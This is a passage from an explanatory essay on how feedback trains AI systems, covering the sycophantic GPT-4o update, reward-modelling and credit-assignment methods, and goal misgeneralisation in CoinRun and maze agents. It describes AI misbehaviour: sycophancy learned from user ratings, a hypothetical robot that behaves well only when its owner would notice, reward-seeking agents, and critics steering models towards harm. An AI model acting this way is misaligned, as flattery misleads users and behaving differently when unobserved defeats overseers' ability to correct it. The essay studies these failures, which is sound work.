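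In the second account, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only part of the cause. The update also included changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

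Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 6 points, and three changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 2.5 points. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but lower after all three.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been specifically asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

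The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The high accuracy of Tien and colleagues' reward models was similarly misleading because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

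OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try certain updates early. In its first account, it had said it was changing how it collected and used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count for much more.

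These are OpenAI's explanations of its own mistake, and it called the part about causes an "early assessment". Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs data, so we know that this data was one of the suspected causes, but not how sycophantic the model would have been without it.

### Training on pairs that differ in one attribute

One way to keep a reward model from crediting the wrong feature is to train it on contrast cases that ordinary comparisons lack. Srivastava and colleagues do this with their method, Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that should make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

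Crome also trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences between answers. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. For example, one answer about volcanoes may be longer and clearer than another, but neither helps someone who asked how to boil an egg. Training pushes the predicted probability of preferring either answer towards 50%, so the longer one should not score higher because of its length.

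The researchers tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. They compared it with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. For reward models of the Bradley-Terry type, the average accuracies were:

| Language model used as a starting point | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
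| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

For two of the three models, Crome's advantage over RRM was largest on safety questions. For the third, its advantage on safety was almost as large as its advantage on reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome did worse than RRM with all three models, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The reward models also remained sensitive to wording. When Srivastava and colleagues reworded the test questions and answers without changing their meaning, the accuracy of one version of Crome fell by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

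Tien and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy on a test set isn't enough, so it also matters how a reward model behaves when something is optimised against it. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write up to 32 answers to each question and had each reward model pick the best. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, with the rest ties. This is encouraging, but choosing among 32 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it for many thousands of steps.

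Crome doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance, which is an advantage because there may be very many. But it requires a list of the features that ought to matter. If the language model that writes the list leaves out honesty, the artificial pairs won't train the reward model to score honest answers higher. The method also needs rewrites that change one attribute at a time. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately possible, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Their theoretical analysis assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. Under these and other simplifying assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes.

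### Separating causes inside the reward model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid using either list. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first alone. The second is meant to hold everything irrelevant, such as length or flattery.

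Several training objectives keep the parts separate. The first part must predict people's choices while holding as little information as possible. The two parts together must contain enough to reconstruct the original description, so the model can't discard what it doesn't use. A small additional network learns to predict people's choices from the second part, and the rest of the model learns to make those predictions fail.

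Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and open-ended conversation. They report that it made reward models more accurate and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. They also used the new reward models to train language models, which is a harder test than picking the best of 32 answers, and report better results than with existing methods.

The method still depends on the comparisons to show which features matter. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one. Length then predicts people's choices, so training drives information about length out of the second part. Reconstructing the description requires that information, so training favors putting it in the first part, where it can affect the reward. The limit on how much the first part can hold might force out information about length, but it could equally force out information about quality if length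 is easier to detect. The improvements that Yang and colleagues report suggest that length and quality are usually less closely linked in real comparisons.

Flattery is a different problem because it can be a real cause of approval. If users give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them, a reward model that tracks the causes of approval should give flattery credit. To exclude it, the developer has to decide that users' approval is a poor guide to answer quality in such cases. The developer can encode that decision in Crome's list of attributes but can't learn it from the thumbs-up data.

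## Feedback to machines that names the fault

A thumbs-down doesn't tell a developer whether the user disliked the flattery, the length or a factual mistake. A user who writes "stop flattering me" has answered that question. The robot's owner could likewise say only "that was bad", or add "the notes", or add "I needed those notes". Suppose the robot is considering nine explanations:

| What the owner may object to | "Bad" | "Bad, the notes" | "Bad, I needed those notes" |
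|---|---|---|---|
| Dusting the shelf | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Watering the plants | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Vacuuming | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Closing the blinds | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Throwing away anything from her desk | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Throwing away anything handwritten | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Throwing away paper instead of recycling it | possible | possible | ruled out |
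| Throwing things away without asking | possible | possible | possible |
| Throwing away things she needs | possible | possible | possible |

The scolding alone doesn't let the robot rule out anything. When she names the notes, the robot can rule out the other four chores, which would otherwise require eligibility traces or counterfactual replays. Her reason lets it rule out three more explanations, which it could otherwise rule out only with contrast cases. The two remaining explanations differ when the robot is sure she doesn't need something, because only one would let it throw that thing away without asking.

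This count assumes that the owner is right about her reason and that the robot can tell what she needs. Either assumption can fail.

### Asking which feature mattered

The simplest way to let a robot use such a reason is to give it a list of features and have the person pick one. Researchers had already used such questions to train classifiers. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) used them to learn a reward in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. They showed people two short drives by a simulated car and asked which one they preferred and which feature was most responsible for their preference. The car's reward had seven features, including its speed and its distance from other cars.

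For features that the person likes, the probability that she names feature f is

P(f) = exp(β θ_f d_f) / Σ exp(β θ_i d_i)

Here θ_f is the weight she gives the feature, d_f is how much the two options differ in it, and β is how reliably she picks the feature that made the most difference. The sum runs over all the features. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to favour the weights that make her answer likely.

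This can separate features that comparisons cannot, such as the numbers of notes and sheets of paper in the tidied desk example. Suppose one desk has one more note than the other, and so one more sheet, and she says the notes made the difference. With β at 2.5, a value from one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, she has a 92% chance of giving this answer if she cares only about notes and an 8% chance if she cares only about sheets. Her answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of notes by about 12. If the odds started even, a second, independent answer naming notes would bring them to 148 to 1.

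In simulations with up to 40 questions, the car learned the true reward faster with feature answers than with comparisons alone, even when the simulated users made mistakes at rates estimated from a few real people. In a laboratory study, people also preferred the driving style the car learned this way.

Surprisingly, people in the pilot compared the drives more reliably when they also had to name a feature. If one drive was better by 0.5, people would choose it an estimated 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% with feature questions. But the method with feature questions also picked drives that differed in only a few features, so the comparisons may have been easier.

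### Marking steps and passages

A person can mark the step where a maths solution goes wrong, even though the solution has no convenient list of features. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used the ratings only up to the first mistake in each solution. If a ten-step solution is wrong, these ratings show which step contains the first mistake, while a verdict on the whole solution leaves all ten steps as possibilities.

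A reward model learned from the marks to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 score about 0.09. The reward model then picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked correct solutions 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

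The researchers didn't use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn from the marks.

People can also mark passages of ordinary prose. According to Cao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that detailed rewards from human annotators worked better than judgements of whole answers. In training, a judgement of a passage can become a reward at the passage's last token instead of at the end of the answer. Cao and colleagues also put their Shapley values at a passage's last token.

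### Scoring separate criteria

Developers now often have a language model check each answer against a list of criteria, such as "says when to see a doctor". The usual method adds up the points and applies the total to every token, so most of the detail is lost. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the criteria separate. They first give each criterion its own credit:

credit = points × (result − group average) / total positive points

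The result is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The group average is the share of the model's answers to the same question that meet the criterion.

Suppose answers are graded on two criteria worth five points each, saying when to see a doctor and giving the right dose, and half of the answers meet each one. An answer that says when to see a doctor but gives the wrong dose gets +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. These add up to 0, so a model trained with the usual method would learn nothing from that answer.

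CoCA then works out which tokens each criterion concerns. It runs the model over the finished answer with and without the criterion in the prompt, and measures how much the probabilities for each next token change. This measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 where nothing changes. A token with divergence d_t gets the weight

w_t = T × exp(βd_t) / Σ exp(βd_u)

where T is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and β now controls how strongly the credit concentrates on the relevant ones. The weights average 1, so CoCA moves the credit around without changing its total.

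Suppose two tokens in a ten-token answer concern the doctor and two others concern the dose. Each pair has a divergence of 0.3 for its own criterion, and every other divergence is 0. With β at 5, each criterion gives its own two tokens a weight of 2.64 and the other eight a weight of 0.59. Adding each token's weighted credits from both criteria gives +0.51 for the doctor tokens, −0.51 for the dose tokens and 0 for the other six. To save computation, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits and spreads the credits from the other criteria evenly across the tokens.

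In 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of scientific answers, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion. Across seven medical and scientific tests, ordinary training on criteria raised the average score from 55.3% to 60.3%, and CoCA raised it to 64.5%. On medical questions, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria it had originally failed, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training. It failed 8.6% of the criteria it had originally met, compared with 10.8% after ordinary training.

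Zhu and colleagues also assigned the same credits to randomly chosen tokens. The average score fell to 53.1%, lower than before training, so giving detailed credit to the wrong tokens can be worse than not training.

CoCA assigns credit fairly well but not precisely. Another language model marked the relevant words for 1,000 pairs of a criterion and an answer, and people checked a fifth of the pairs. The average divergence was higher at the marked words than elsewhere in 988 pairs, but it was at least twice as high in only 47.0% of the medical pairs and 61.6% of the scientific ones.

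### Crediting the reasoning or the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, a mistake in the answer may have started much earlier. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task in which a model reasons about a product's picture and description, then gives the product's packaged weight and dimensions and whether it folds. A program can check each value separately. But if the model gets the weight wrong and the folding right, the check doesn't show which sentences of the reasoning led to which value.

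AnchorCredit estimates this from the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the tokens that state the weight attend mostly to the sentence "The frame is steel", that sentence gets the credit or blame for the weight. If no value clearly stands out, the sentence gets the overall advantage, as under GRPO.

The researchers compared separate credit for the final values, for the reasoning, and for both:

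| What gets separate credit | Error in weight | Error in dimensions | Folding score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 30.86% | 22.48% | 89.55% |
| Final values only | 30.80% | 21.88% | 89.39% |
| Reasoning only | 25.27% | 19.90% | 92.54% |
| Both | 25.12% | 19.68% | 91.31% |

Nearly all the improvement came from attributing the feedback to the reasoning. Correcting only the stated weight hardly helped, presumably because the reasoning that produced it stayed the same.

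Each row in the table comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues trained three models with each method, the average error in weight fell from 28.35% with GRPO to 26.10% with AnchorCredit, a smaller gain than the one in the table. The links between sentences and values were also imperfect. On a scale where 100% means complete agreement with another language model's labels, they scored 76.50% on one set of answers, compared with 61.09% for keyword matching.

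### Learning from written criticism

A reviewer writing free text can name a fault that no existing list of faults includes. *More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes work that uses written criticism only to improve later attempts from work that uses it in training. In the first case, the model's parameters stay the same, so someone may have to repeat the criticism in another conversation.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of making the lesson last. In the first, the model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original question, without the critique, according to

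advantage = score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

If one of four first answers is right and all four second answers are right, each second answer has an advantage of 0.75 over the first answers' average. Comparing the second answers with their own average would give an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing in the cases where the critiques worked best.

The second method adds another task to ordinary training. The model has to predict what the critic will write about its answer. These are some of the results for single attempts without any critique:

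| Test | GRPO | Learning from revised answers | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Simply letting the model see critiques and revise its answers during ordinary training taught it to use criticism, but didn't improve its first attempts at the liar puzzles (35.2%), which it made without criticism.

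Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, not what was wrong with it. The method based on revised answers did worse with this feedback. But the critic was a language model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. Some of the improvement from full critiques may have come from information about the puzzles in the larger model's critiques, which a critic who can tell only that something is wrong could not provide.

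### Learning from users' replies

Users criticise language models all the time without meaning to train them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these replies directly. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its earlier answer:

advantage = log [ P(token, given the reply) / P(token, without the reply) ]

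In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of a word in the explanation from 60% to 6%, that word's advantage is −2.3. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%, the advantage of "yes" is +0.18. The user didn't mark any words, so the model uses its understanding of the complaint to identify the faulty ones.

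The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general answers, from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions, and from 13.7% to 16.2% on creative writing. With conversations chosen at random, these scores rose less (to 50.7%, 84.5% and 14.0%), and the score for difficult maths and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Replies unrelated to the answer produced advantages close to zero, so a change of subject did little harm.

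Zhu and colleagues had less success with a similar method that used criteria instead of replies. They trained a model to match the predictions it made when shown the criteria, and its average score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. They point out that a model can write better answers when it sees the criteria and still be a poor guide to what was wrong with an answer it wrote without them. Users' replies may work better because they respond to a particular answer, whereas the criteria are the same whatever the model wrote.

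### Critics who give the wrong reason

All these methods can generalize from a mistaken reason as efficiently as from a correct one. People don't always know what they want. Basu and colleagues mention earlier research in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did, but preferred a more defensive one.

The simulations with imperfect users showed that random mistakes are manageable. Basu and colleagues also tried letting people answer "I don't know", in which case the robot learns only from the comparison. That way, people don't have to guess when several features matter about equally.

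A consistent mistake is more serious. Suppose the owner hates having her desk touched but always says "it was handwritten" because that sounds more reasonable. If the robot uses the formula above and treats her answers as independent, three of them put the odds at about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the wrong feature. The robot could limit the weight it gives to repeated reasons and check them against a contrast case, such as her reaction when it moves a flyer on the desk. The simulated users made only random mistakes, so those results don't show how well a robot would handle a consistent mistake like hers.

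A critic may also want to mislead. In tests with simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method adapted quickly. After only 50 exchanges, users with a particular taste in style would prefer the new answers over 85% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting replies, but didn't report testing this.

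### Critics that are language models

In CoCA, a language model decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If it wrongly marks a dose as safe, the method rewards the tokens that recommend that dose. When Zhu and colleagues had a second language model score the finished answers, CoCA's lead over ordinary training shrank only from 4.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The remaining lead makes it less likely that CoCA merely learned the first model's scoring biases, though both models could make the same mistake.

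Two of the seven tests provide better evidence because they use multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the medical test, CoCA scored 77.6%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary training. On the scientific test, it scored 54.4%, compared with 51.6%. AnchorCredit avoids the problem during training by checking the model's answers against recorded values, but it only works on tasks where such values exist.

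### Faults the learner cannot represent

A passenger who felt sick on sharp bends would have found no suitable answer among Basu and colleagues' seven features. She would have had to pick something close, such as speed, and the car might then have driven too slowly on straight roads. The household robot has a similar problem with "I needed those notes" if it can detect handwriting but cannot tell what its owner needs.

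Written criticism isn't limited to a fixed list of faults, but the learner still has to understand it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found smaller gains in models with less training in following instructions. One of these models improved by only 0.9 percentage points on the test of general answers.

Criticism may also help a learner develop features it lacks, and Song and colleagues argue that this is why predicting critiques helps. A model that rarely succeeds gets little information from rewards, but every critique gives it something to predict, and predicting the critiques may require it to represent distinctions it never learned from rewards. Their mathematical analysis supports this for a simplified model early in training. The results on the liar puzzles are consistent with it, but they don't directly show what the model had learned to represent.

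### What detailed feedback costs

Detailed human feedback can be expensive, which Cao and colleagues give as a reason for calculating credit automatically. How much extra work it takes depends on how easily someone could judge the output as a whole. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a program could check most final answers, so marking steps took far more work. Without an answer key, a person would have to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether the solution was correct, so recording its location would add little work.

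Developers can also choose which solutions to label. The same researchers estimated that labelling mainly wrong solutions that looked convincing made each label about 2.6 times as useful. They tested this with a large reward model in place of human labellers.

Automatic methods need more computation per step but may need fewer steps. AnchorCredit's extra pass through the model took 13.45% of its training time. On medical questions, ordinary training took 35 hours to reach its best score, and CoCA passed that score after 12 hours. These times don't include the work of writing the criteria. The medical training set has 17,926 questions with an average of 7.46 criteria each, or about 134,000 criteria.

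Users' replies take almost no effort to collect, but only about 3% of the conversations in the original collection passed the filter for useful feedback. A company with millions of users can discard the rest and still have enough. A household robot with one owner receives far fewer complaints, so it has more reason to ask her what was wrong.

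## From corrected behaviour to values

Suppose the robot has worked out, or its owner has told it, that she scolded it for throwing away the notes, and it now leaves her notes alone. She can see that its behaviour has changed, but not what it now counts as a reason to keep something. At least three lessons fit what has happened so far: don't destroy what someone needs, don't throw away handwriting, and don't throw away notes when the owner will notice.

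Any of these would have saved the notes on her desk. They lead to different behaviour with other things the robot may find:

| What the robot finds | Lesson about need | Lesson about handwriting | Lesson about being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her notes, on her desk | keep | keep | keep |
| A printed train ticket for tomorrow | keep | throw away | throw away |
| Last year's handwritten shopping list, behind the fridge | throw away | keep | throw away |
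| Notes for a talk, which she thinks she left on a train | keep | keep | throw away |

The lessons in each pair lead to different actions in two of the last three rows. If the robot throws away the ticket, the owner will soon find out and can correct it. The notes for the talk are harder, because she won't scold the robot for destroying something she thinks she has already lost. She could correct a robot that cares only about whether she notices only by discovering something it expected to stay hidden, for instance by checking the bin, and even then it might learn only that she checks the bin.

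### Why feedback doesn't choose between the lessons

The argument has four premises:

1. Training changes the robot only through feedback on what it did in the situations it met.
2. In those situations, all three lessons led to the same actions.
3. The robot would therefore have received the same feedback whichever lesson it had learned, so the feedback gave it no reason to replace one lesson with another.
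4. In some new situations, the lessons lead to different actions.

So feedback alone doesn't determine what the robot will do in the new situations. A learner also can't tell from identical reprimands what its owner wants, but this argument is about what the learner itself ends up pursuing. The argument applies even if the owner never makes a mistake.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the conditions used in training. The paper shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. The agent could also end up with the right goal.

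One reply is that learners can use prior knowledge and language to choose among the lessons. A person who hears "I needed those notes" doesn't seriously consider that the trouble was the handwriting. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about why people keep things, so it would probably favour the lesson about need over the other two. On this view, the argument about feedback is correct, but learners have more than feedback to go on.

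The reply works well against the lesson about handwriting, which a robot can drop once it understands the owner's sentence, but less well against the lesson about being noticed. A robot could fully understand that she needs her notes and still protect them only when she would find out if it didn't. It would even need that understanding to predict when she would be angry. Much therefore depends on which lesson the learner tends to pick up, and in the best-known experiment on this, the learner picked up the wrong one.

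### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

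The agent became good at reaching the end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. It had kept its skills but was using them to pursue a different goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

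The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update were such a stand-in. The two failures look different to a developer who checks the score, because an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on it while behaving badly, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward that had trained it.

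Goal misgeneralisation also differs from incompetence. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid, one in which the agent was heading for some goal and one in which it was a simple device that reacted to whatever was in front of it. The probability that the agent was heading for a goal was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves to test the definition, and they acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

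### What the CoinRun agent had learned

The agent's behaviour could mean that it learned to run right or that it learned to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going.

Like many reinforcement learning agents, this one had a policy and a separate set of value estimates that helped train the policy. The estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been during training. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the estimates had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, so a developer who looked only at the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

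Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

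The agent with the keys treated a means as an end, although it was rewarded only for the end. People can also build this mistake into the reward. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only because it leads to something else. For example, the owner might praise the robot for a clear desk because she can then find her notes. If the robot comes to value clear desks, it has learned correctly from her praise, and the mistake is in what she praised.

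Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the real goal that are easier for their networks to learn, or that the agents encounter more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

### Contrast cases for the coin

The simplest remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could then handle coins placed anywhere. This is encouraging because the agent had never seen a coin in the other 80%.

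A few contrast cases aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied how often the true goal and the substitute called for different behaviour. Ordinary training worked in one kind once the two goals differed in this way in about 1% of mazes, but the other two kinds required about 10%.

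Their explanation is that training stops at a nearly optimal policy, and a rare mistake barely lowers the average score. Suppose the robot practises in a simulator where it can score between 0 and 1 each day, and a printed ticket turns up on one day in a hundred. A robot that spares only handwriting scores 1 on the other 99 days and 0 on that one, so its average is 0.99. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop at this one.

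Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead have a second program choose the practice situations. It looks for those with the greatest *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

The second program would give the robot only days with tickets, on which its regret is 1. The robot would have to start sparing tickets to lower that regret. The researchers prove that if training gets within 0.02 of the lowest worst-case regret, the robot will lose at most 0.02 on average, whatever mix of the available situations it meets later.

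Real training falls short of this ideal. In one of the two kinds of maze where ordinary training needed about 10% of practice mazes to separate the two goals, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The best of them worked in every kind of maze even with only one such practice maze in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the mazes with keys and chests. If no practice situation separated the goals, the methods could succeed only by creating one that did.

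The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in the contrast cases. The robot's owner can give reliable rewards for tickets, but not for notes she believes she has lost. A simulator whose simulated owner sees everything could give them, as long as the robot doesn't treat real days differently from simulated ones.

### Agents that ask which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate the goals without new rewards. Their agent collected images from 50 levels with moved coins. A program compared these with images from training and produced two candidate goals, one matching the coin and the other matching the right-hand end of the level. A person could look at an example of each and say which was correct. After this one answer, the agent trained itself on the chosen goal.

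| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing both candidate goals equally | 65.42% |
| Agent told which candidate is correct | 71.70% |

One answer to a well-chosen question helped the agent considerably here. The robot could similarly ask its owner whether she would rather keep the train ticket or the old shopping list. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the method is proprietary and was tested by the researchers' own company on a single game. Candidate goals are also easier to find when a picture shows how they differ, and no picture of a desk would show whether a robot protects what its owner needs or only avoids being caught.

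An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave a CoinRun agent a supervisor and found that its performance consistently improved when it could ask for help. But when the agent's internal state determined whether it asked, it asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all. An agent that has never needed to detect coins is unlikely to notice when one is in an unusual place, so it has no reason to ask for help.

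### Earlier lessons that outlast retraining

A designer who finds that an agent has learned the wrong lesson can retrain it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the first lesson after retraining. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then retrained copies of them to find a different object. They offered each of the 108 agents, including those trained only once, 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

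The agents' choices between two objects were surprisingly orderly, even though training hadn't taught them how to choose. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then predicted its other choices from the difference between two objects' scores. For 89.73% of pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will pick up.

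Features of the first object kept some of their value after retraining, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned much less about the new features. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then black crosses tends to value crosses more, and black less, than if black had come with a new shape. This resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, and Brown and Young's mathematical model of it draws partly on Rescorla's work. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

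If the robot first learned to stay away from the desk and its owner later trains it to protect what she needs, it may therefore do some of both. The mazes were deliberately simple, so the result is evidence that the order of lessons can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it matters for larger systems.

Retraining could also leave the old lesson intact. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers models that behave as if they contained several policies, each for different conditions. Training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies. A robot with one policy for when its owner is at home and another for when she is away could respond to scolding by using the at-home policy more often. The paper describes its demonstrations as simple and artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

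### Whether reward becomes the goal

The lesson about being noticed is a special case of the more general lesson to do whatever brings approval. Researchers disagree about whether training with reward tends to produce agents that want reward.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and generally shapes the agent without becoming its aim. The learning rule in COACH shows how this is possible. The owner's judgement determines how far the robot's policy changes, but the policy doesn't need to represent her judgement to choose the next action. If the robot spared the notes because it recognised that she needed them, her thanks would strengthen that recognition.

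Turner uses the term *reward optimizer* for an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A robot of this kind would rather destroy notes and be thanked than save them without thanks. Turner later specified that his essay was about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, which include the method Langosco and colleagues used.

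Agents that plan are a clear case for the opposing view. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disputed Turner's claim and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms aim at reward. Ho and colleagues' feedback-maximising learner is an example, since it will take undeserved thanks whenever it foresees them. It is harder to say whether capable agents will come to resemble this learner without being designed to.

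There is a reason to think they might. Varied training works against a substitute such as "run right" because the substitute eventually fails to bring reward. The aim of getting reward can't fail this way, because any behaviour that training rewards also meets that aim. As training becomes more varied, fewer simple substitutes survive, and the aim of getting reward stands out more among those that do. More contrast cases therefore protect against substitutes such as handwriting and desks, but not against approval itself, unless the feedback comes from someone who can see what the agent tried to hide.

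Turner argues that training can strengthen only what the agent is already doing. If the robot already acts on what its owner needs and earns her thanks, it may never come to care separately about being thanked. Brown and Young's agents offer some support for this, because their early values persisted and limited what they learned later. But those agents were small, and none could have considered where its rewards came from.

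In CoinRun, the agent ran past a coin worth 10 points to the right-hand end of the level. This could mean that it wanted to reach that end rather than get reward, or that it wanted reward and wrongly expected to find it there. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to let the agent know where the reward was and see whether it still ran right.

### Blame from a parent and blame from a stranger

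Turner's account gives the source of a reward no special role. Minsky (2005), in *Part II. Attachments and Goals*, a draft of part of his book *The Emotion Machine*, proposed that the source matters greatly for children. His example is Carol, a girl filling a cup with mud to make a pretend cake.

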